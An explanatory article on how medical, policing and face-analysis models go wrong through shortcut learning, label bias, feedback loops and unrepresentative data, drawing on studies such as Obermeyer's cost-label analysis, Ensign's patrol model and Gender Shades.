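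Similar results keep appearing. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, published in February 2026, found lower odds of death among patients who had been in intensive care or had trouble swallowing, and attributes this to closer monitoring and earlier help. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He develops readable models, so he has a stake in the claim, but the pneumonia data alone provide at least three likely examples.

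van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, describe what these models predict as risk "under current care". They find the same problem in QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored the fact that some people in their data had started taking statins during the study. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar patients took the drug. The remedy they recommend is to estimate each patient's risk separately under each treatment on offer, which requires suitable data and explicit assumptions about cause and effect.

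Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it would have caught the asthma rule, but it doesn't catch every harmful model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones do. The patients with fast-growing tumors lose a treatment that would have helped them and die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

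### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

The pneumonia project gave its models a list of findings that doctors had chosen, whereas a model for medical images gets the raw pixels, which contain much that no doctor would list. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the consequences in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

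A neural network trained to identify the source of an image was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Knowing the source helps predict pneumonia in the combined collection, because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only 20% of those without it. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from one place, so these lower scores are better measures of how well the network detected pneumonia. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which is in line with the single-hospital results, though uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.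 The network was probably never as good at detecting pneumonia as the 0.931 suggested.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on the mixed test images rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

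A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold when the model is used. Hospitals often serve different populations, so a network that uses the hospital as a shortcut can also have different error rates for different groups, even if it has learned nothing about the groups themselves.

### Why training favors the easy feature

The images also contained real signs of pneumonia, and nothing in the loss penalized the network for using them. A small example shows why training can still favor a shortcut. Let the label y be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let the model's prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The shortcut x₁ is a strong signal equal to 3y, and the sign of disease x₂ is a weak signal equal to y. Either alone is enough to predict every label perfectly.

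Both weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error. The slope for each weight is proportional to the size of its feature, so every step raises w₁ three times as much as w₂. The error reaches zero when w₁ is 0.3 and w₂ is 0.1, where the shortcut contributes 0.9 to the prediction for a sick patient and the sign of disease contributes only 0.1. Training then stops because the slope is also zero, so the model never learns to rely more on the sign of disease. At a hospital where the shortcut points the other way, the prediction for a sick patient is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the model classifies the patient as healthy.

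Real networks are far more complicated, but they too tend to learn strong, simple features first, which researchers call simplicity bias. On an X-ray, the letter a radiographer adds to mark the left or right side looks much the same in every image from one hospital, while pneumonia is a hazy patch that varies in shape and position. Zech and colleagues found that such letters could help the network identify the hospital. The tendency to learn simple features first also helps a model generalize from its examples, so developers can't simply switch it off.

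### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that these networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that their accuracy dropped at new hospitals. The way developers had collected the training images created nearly ideal conditions for learning such shortcuts.

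One remedy is to take the images with and without COVID-19 from similar sources. The team tried this with a second dataset, but the networks again did worse on outside data, according to the trade magazine Clinical Lab Products. DeGrave and colleagues add that even a successful test on outside data does not rule out shortcuts. Another hospital may label or position its patients' images in the same way, so the shortcut would work there too.

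Developers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks trained to detect one kind of difference, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists. It found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those could still contain other kinds. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason there were still no clinically viable imaging models a year into the pandemic, and warns that more data does not necessarily help.

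### Reading race from an X-ray

Networks can also recognize characteristics of the patient that doctors can't see in the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, including images from sources outside the training data, and between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans. Differences in body mass index or disease could not explain this, since predictions from each alone had AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61, respectively.

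A network that can recognize race does not necessarily diagnose one group worse than another. In the chest X-rays that Ceccon and colleagues used, a network could recognize the protected attribute almost perfectly, but the gap in diagnostic performance between the groups stayed small until the researchers falsified the labels.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that disease classifiers use demographic shortcuts. Methods for removing the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on new images from the original source. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on the original data often no longer did at other hospitals. The models that did best there were often those whose internal calculations contained the least information about patients' demographics. A hospital therefore has to measure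 the gaps on its own patients rather than rely on a developer's fairness results from elsewhere.

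## Records that measure the wrong thing: health costs and arrests

Developers often train a model on a substitute for the quantity they care about because their records don't contain it. The pneumonia researchers used hospital deaths this way. One American company used spending on care to measure how much care patients needed, and police software has used recorded incidents to measure crime. Both records depend partly on how institutions treat people, which leads to measurement bias. Researchers often call this label bias when it affects the label. Ceccon and colleagues cite medical records and arrests as examples of label bias.

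### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex medical problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. Places in these programs are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

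In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial model's outputs, but this team also had the model's inputs and knew which label it predicted. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

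### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Medical measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year, and care for white patients $34,059. The bias arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

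An accurate prediction of cost can be a biased measure of need. If a hypothetical health system spends $2,000 per illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, a correct prediction of $8,000 means four illnesses for a white patient and five for a Black patient, yet both get the same score. A model that predicts cost more accurately reproduces this difference more exactly.

Every patient had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments because of transport, work or child care. They also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

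Comparing the groups' average scores would not have revealed the bias. Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so a score that measured illness would have differed more between the groups than the algorithm's score did. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, which made the algorithm seem, if anything, to favor Black patients slightly.

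### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three models of their own, which differed only in their labels. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the next year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Black patients made up 12% of the whole sample.

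| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models' accuracy differed much less, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign that the choice mattered. Avoidable cost may be a better label than total cost even for a hospital that only wants to save money. These programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care.

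A different calculation in the study gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients in the original algorithm's top 3% with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This calculation uses patients' actual health in the following year, which is not available when a model makes its predictions. It measures the size of the original gap, and a new label would not necessarily close all of it.

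Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### What the maker and regulators did

The algorithm, which the published study did not name, was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They began an unpaid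 collaboration to build a better label into a future version.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

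That reply is accurate, but it doesn't answer the complaint. As with the asthma rule, a prediction can be useful to an insurer and still mislead a hospital. Here the hospital needed to know how ill patients were, not what they would cost. Optum was not the only organization to confuse the two. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. It declined to comment on the study, as did eight large insurers that Scientific American contacted for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

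In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in medical algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A review limited to algorithms that use race would have missed Impact Pro, which did not take race as an input. New York later required insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination, but the rule, described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, applies to whom insurers cover and what they charge, not to which patients are chosen for extra care.

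### Better inputs and other labels

Developers who have only a cost label can still reduce the harm by leaving some features out. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model used 150 features. The other used 128, all describing current health, and left out past costs and demographics. At every program size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more Black patients.

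Their explanation is mathematical. Let Y be the true quantity (illness), Y′ the recorded one (cost), X the features a model keeps, and Z a feature it could drop. Suppose that among people with the same X, those with a higher Z tend to have a higher Y′ but a lower Y. A model trained on Y′ will raise its prediction as Z rises, which moves the prediction away from Y. If the model is linear in Z, dropping Z is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error on Y. The same holds if Z is uncorrelated with Y. Past spending may be such a feature, because if two patients are equally ill, the one with higher past spending will probably cost more next year without being any sicker.

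A small sample of records may also be enough to spot a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method for comparing labels on the same hospital data. Using records for 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could identify which of the three labels was least biased.

Medical tools can err in different directions. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) examined models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. In Maryland and Florida, the models more often wrongly rated Black and low-income patients as high risk, and more often missed white patients who did return. If a hospital uses such a score to offer help, this error may give Black patients more help than an accurate score would, whereas Impact Pro's error gave them less.

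Measurement bias can affect a model's features as well as its label. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate blood oxygen, give systematically different readings across racial groups, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes. Records of relatives' cancers are also less complete for Black patients. Anna Zink of the University of Chicago and her colleagues found that adding race to a cancer-risk model could correct for this, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*. A model that includes race can give less weight to an empty family history where the records are poor, so removing race in that situation would make the model less fair.

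### Diagnoses miss illness too

Diagnoses are a closer measure of illness than spending, but they also depend on who sees a doctor and what the doctor writes down. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) looked for missing diagnoses in UK Biobank. This research project tested every participant's blood at enrollment, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anemia.

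The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood tests, then used each to pick the 10% of undiagnosed people most worth testing. The models trained on diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal results. Among the main models for anemia, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people who already had abnormal blood tests, so a developer who judged the models by later diagnoses would have chosen that one.

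A single abnormal result is not enough for a diagnosis, and some of these people may not have needed one. Several years later, researchers retested participants who still had no record of anemia, and only 26% were still in the anemic range.

The gaps in the records disadvantaged different groups depending on the condition. Doctors recorded anemia more often in non-white participants and in those from the poorest areas, even after the researchers adjusted for severity. Non-white participants waited longer for a diabetes diagnosis after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. So replacing cost with diagnoses, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, probably leaves some bias, and its direction may vary by disease and country.

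### Crime records in Oakland

Place-based predictive policing uses past incidents to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. PredPol, a leading product of the 2010s, adapted a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. For a place r at time t, its predicted rate of incidents is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the place's background rate, and each past incident, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that fades as time passes. The parameter θ controls how strongly one incident raises the forecast, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. The formula contains nothing about residents, and PredPol said its software could "eliminate profiling concerns", as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports. But police can record only the incidents they discover or hear about.

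Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on 2010 drug crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated where drug use took place by combining a national survey of drug use with the demographics of Oakland's residents. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere (Oakland North, *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*), although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

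In the simulation, the algorithm sent police back to the areas with the most arrests. According to an account by the American Mathematical Society, this targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, even though estimated drug use was slightly higher among white people. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would lead to extra arrests, the model's decisions shaped the data behind its next predictions, creating a feedback loop.

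PredPol objected that the Oakland result did not reflect its product. It told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good reason, and the exclusion means the Oakland result doesn't describe how cities used the product. Others asked whether the finding still applied when PredPol used crime reports and not arrests. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But drug offenses rarely have a victim who calls the police, so even crime reports about drugs depend heavily on where officers look. Surveys are also imperfect, and police may have been targeting drug dealing rather than drug use.

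### A feedback loop between two equal districts

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out why such loops form. In their simplest model, software sends one officer to one of two districts each day, choosing at random with probability proportional to each district's recorded crimes. A crime enters the records only if the officer finds it.

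Suppose that districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and that a patrol finds a crime on half of its days in either place. Past policing has left 60 crimes on record in A and 40 in B. If software assigns an officer in proportion to recorded crime, then over the next 100 days the officer spends about 60 days in A and finds 30 crimes, and about 40 days in B and finds 20. The records now show 90 crimes in A and 60 in B, so A still has 60% of recorded crime and gets 60% of the patrols. Every new record is accurate, but no amount of new data corrects the original error. If the software always chose the district with more recorded crime, the officer would never visit B again.

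Chance can also move the split. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, a type of probability curve between 0 and 1. The starting records determine the curve's shape. With 60 and 40 crimes on record, the share averages 60% and falls between 50% and 70% about 19 times in 20. If each district starts with one recorded crime, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of two identical districts will end up with more than 90% of the patrols.

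Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the model's long-run result more extreme. If patrols find crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is only 52%. This happens because each patrol in B adds slightly more to the records on average than a patrol in A, and the model uses those records to choose where to patrol the next day. The shift can take a very long time. If the two districts start with equal records, A's records have to grow roughly a thousandfold before B gets even two thirds of the patrols.

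Software that discards old records can reach the extreme much faster, because the total number of records stays small and each new crime counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for two Oakland districts, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged on the district with more estimated drug use, although its correct share of patrols was 56.7%.

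Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, with a larger share discarded in districts that police visit more often. In the first example, the software would keep 40% of the 30 crimes from A and 60% of the 20 from B, leaving 12 from each, which correctly shows equal crime. When the researchers filtered the inputs to PredPol's algorithm this way, its simulated patrols fluctuated around the correct split. The remedy depends on patrols finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, which may not happen if officers watch some residents more closely than others.

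### Whether victims' reports break the loop

Police learn of many crimes, such as burglary and car theft, because a victim reports them. These reports enter the records even when a district has no patrols, so they should weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues agree, but conclude that reports alone don't remove it.

Their formula suggests that the remaining error is often small. If victims report crime at its true rate and the software gives equal weight to their reports and to patrols' discoveries, two districts with equal crime end up with equal patrols, no matter how uneven the original records were. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, B gets 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, about one percentage point more than its fair share. The busier of the two Oakland districts gets 59.9% when it should get 56.7%. But when the researchers simulated PredPol's actual algorithm, it still seemed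 prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

These calculations assume that people report crime equally often everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't. If A and B have equal crime but residents of A report twice the share of it, A will end up with two thirds of the patrols. Patrols that find crime equally often in both places don't correct this. Victims' reports can therefore break the feedback loop and still leave measurement bias in the data.

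There is less evidence from real use. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not examine PredPol's actual predictions. It also describes research in Los Angeles by PredPol's founders, who said that people of color made up about the same proportion of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' choices did, but it can't show that either method matched the true distribution of crime, since analysts may rely on the same skewed records.

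### Predictive policing in 2026

Place-based prediction was still debated in the United States in July 2026. That month, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, called predictive policing one of the most debated and most often misunderstood policing strategies. The series covers what the evidence supports and what has fallen short.

Other systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt carried a 404 Media report that the US Border Patrol was analyzing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then stopped drivers they did not suspect of any specific crime. If such a program later learned from what police found when they searched these drivers, its data would have the same gap as in the patrol example, because police would learn nothing about the drivers they never stopped.

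### When nobody can observe the true quantity

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the cost label because the hospital had diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings for the same patients. Those records measure illness imperfectly, but better than spending does, and researchers can improve on them by testing people directly, as UK Biobank did. Police departments have no such test for crime. Surveys can estimate how common some offenses are, but they can't provide a correct label for every street or person.

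Courts use risk scores, including the much-disputed COMPAS, to help decide whom to detain before trial. Developers want to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but they train the models on whether police arrest the defendant again. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county to see whether such a model should include the neighborhood of the arrest. The neighborhood should help predict future arrests, because police make more arrests where they patrol more.

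It is harder to say whether including the neighborhood also helps predict crime. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from the heavily policed neighborhood may have committed fewer offenses, since each offense there was more likely to lead to an arrest. If so, including the neighborhood makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. The researchers had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving the neighborhood out gave better predictions when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it gave better predictions when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not determine from the arrest data which assumption was true.

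## Face analysis and the people missing from the photographs

Some groups barely appeared in collections of face photographs. This is representation bias, and it differs from the problem with health spending and arrest records, which led to model errors about groups that appeared in them in large numbers. Representation bias became the usual explanation when face software failed on women and on people with dark skin. It explains part of the failures, but researchers who balanced the number of photographs from each group in the training data have not always achieved equal error rates.

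Face software does two main jobs. Classification puts a single photograph into a category, such as male or female. Matching compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. A false positive in matching, where two different people are identified as the same person, can put the wrong person on a list of suspects. Evidence about one job doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

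### How a face model learns

A matching network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists serves as a measure of how different the faces are. Google's Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on three photographs at a time: two of one person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n). The loss for each trio was

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

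where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the two photographs of the same person are closer together, by at least m, than the photographs of different people. After enough training, the network can also compare people it has never processed before. Whoever uses it picks a threshold, and the software reports a match when two faces are more similar than that.

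Suppose group A supplies 98% of the training examples and group B the other 2%. The average loss is then 0.98 times A's loss plus 0.02 times B's. A change to the parameters that lowers A's loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.40 still lowers the average by 0.0018, so training makes the change.

If a developer trains a matching network on random pairs of people, only one pair in 2,500 consists of two members of B. Few training steps then push the network to separate members of B from each other, so it may give different people in B similar lists of numbers, which leads to false positives. Developers can offset some of this by deliberately choosing difficult trios, as FaceNet did.

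Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) write in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* that training often ignores samples from the smaller group. That claim is too strong for large networks, which can fit nearly all their training examples, including the rare ones. These networks are more likely to fail on new faces from the smaller group, because a few hundred people show less of how a group's faces vary than many thousands do.

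### Benchmarks with the same gaps

A benchmark with enough photographs of every demographic group would have exposed these failures. The standard benchmark for face matching, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was a collection of celebrity photographs from the web. Han and Jain estimated in 2014 that it was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Popular public training sets also consisted of celebrity photographs, so they tended to lack the same people as the benchmark.

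In the same year, Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook reported in *DeepFace* that their network had scored 97.35% on the benchmark, compared with 97.53% for people. In the paper's subtitle, they described this as closing the gap to human-level performance. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) pointed out in *Gender Shades* that nobody had broken the 97.35% down by race or gender.

The benchmark's main test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, so a score of 97.35% means 159 wrong answers. This invented breakdown shows what readers could miss if they saw only such a score.

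| Group | Pairs | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well represented | 5,700 | 114 | 2% |
| Rare | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| All | 6,000 | 159 | 2.65% |

The error rate for the rare group is more than seven times that for the larger group, yet the overall score is still close to human accuracy. Developers trying to raise that score also have little reason to work on the problem, because halving the larger group's errors would remove 57, while cutting the rare group's error rate to 2% would remove only 39.

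Part of the skew may come from how developers collected the photographs. They usually ran a face detector over pictures from the web, so any face the detector missed never entered the collection. Wu and colleagues blame such failures for the skew in Adience, a benchmark of Flickr photographs for classifying age and gender. Buolamwini and Gebru could label the skin type of 2,194 people in Adience, and only 302 of them had darker skin.

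Face detectors can't be the whole cause of the imbalance, though. Color FERET, an older US government collection, was photographed in a laboratory, yet it has only a tenth as many African men as white men. IJB-A, a government benchmark from 2015, was built without face detectors and was intended to be geographically diverse. Even so, 79.6% of its subjects had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin.

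Some people were missing from the labels as well. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on Adience that scored 94% on other Adience photographs but 52% on 3,000 photographs from their own collections, which included many non-binary people. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the classifier could only output "male" or "female". More photographs would not have fixed that part without another category, which the researchers later added.

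### Early reports of unequal errors

Specialists had published evidence of unequal accuracy long before it became a public issue. In March 2003 Phillips, Grother and colleagues reported the results of a US government test, the *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, which used visa photographs of 37,437 people. The best systems' identification rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher for men than for women. Klare and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, found lower matching accuracy for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

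In 2015, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, reported that all nine gender classification algorithms it tested did worse on women than on men, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, NIST used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, and none of the ten locations it included was in Africa or the Caribbean.

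The failure the public noticed was in Google Photos, a different kind of software, which sorts users' pictures by what appears in them. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labeled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologized and removed the label. In January 2018 Wired reported that searches in the app for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still returned nothing, even when a user's collection included pictures of them.

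A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training data is a plausible explanation, but it is unconfirmed because Google has not published the data. Whatever the data contained, the usual loss for image labeling depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label, so it penalizes calling a person a gorilla no more than calling a person a bicycle.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini, at MIT, and Gebru, at Microsoft Research, tested gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling to software developers. Existing benchmarks had too few women with darker skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these had high shares of women and, together, a wide range of skin types.

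The researchers recorded skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and cover people of many complexions. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Three people labeled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that a labeling error of one type would rarely change a photograph's group.

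In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three services. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service misclassified.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

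Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each service's errors. Comparing error rates by skin type or gender alone would have understated the disparity. IBM's service, for example, misclassified 22.4% of all darker-skinned people and 20.3% of all women.

An older benchmark, IJB-A, would have made the same services look much better. If their error rates for each group had stayed the same, IJB-A's mix of people would have given IBM an overall error of 5.1%, Face++ 3.3% and Microsoft 2.2%. The actual errors would probably have been higher, because IJB-A's photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits.

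Photo quality was an obvious alternative explanation, since the European portraits were generally sharper than those from Rwanda and Senegal. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and whose parliament had members of many skin types. On those portraits, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

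The study could not test whether missing training data caused the errors, because none of the companies had described their data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin color itself might not be responsible, because it may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' photographs.

Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM (2018) investigated the gap in accuracy in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Digitally altering skin tone made little difference to the classifications, and tests with the hair cropped out indicated that hair didn't explain the gap either. Their evidence pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to makeup, which the classifiers used as a strong sign that a face was a woman's. IBM had an interest in the answer, but the findings are compatible with representation bias, because a classifier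 trained on few Black women could easily mistake the features of other women for the features of women in general.

### How the companies replied

Face++ did not respond, but IBM announced a new version of its service and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of portraits. In June 2018 Microsoft said it had cut its error rates for darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20.

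Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, using the services as of August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Such large improvements in little more than a year show that the errors were not an unavoidable result of photographing dark skin. They don't isolate the cause, because Microsoft, for instance, had both collected more varied training photographs and changed the classifier.

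Amazon objected that the researchers had tested classification, while police used its software for matching. The objection was fair as a description of what the audit measured, but it didn't excuse the classifier's errors.

### The NIST report of 2019

In December 2019, NIST published a much larger study of face matching, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Gender Shades had prompted NIST to begin assessing demographic differences, although NIST staff had taken part in the 2003 study.

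In comparisons of two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched different people (a false positive) 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False positives were also more common among women than men, usually by a factor of two to five. False negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of one person, differed much less between groups. The algorithms varied widely, and in database searches NIST could not detect a difference in false positives for some of the most accurate ones.

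Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, while most Western algorithms did badly on them. Earlier research had found the same pattern, and Buolamwini and Gebru had included Face++ partly to see whether it held for gender classification. The simplest explanation is that developers in China train on more East Asian faces. But NIST did not try to establish causes, and developers in different countries may also differ in other ways.

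### Training on equal numbers

Experimenters can test the missing-data explanation directly by training networks that differ only in who appears in their training photographs. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) did this for gender in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They trained 42 networks, one for each combination of two photograph collections, three loss functions and seven ratios of men to women.

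Training face-matching networks on equal numbers of men and women did not make them equally accurate for both. The accuracy gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, and the networks with the smallest gaps were not the most accurate for either sex. If a shortage of women in the data were the main cause of the gap, equal numbers should have closed most of it.

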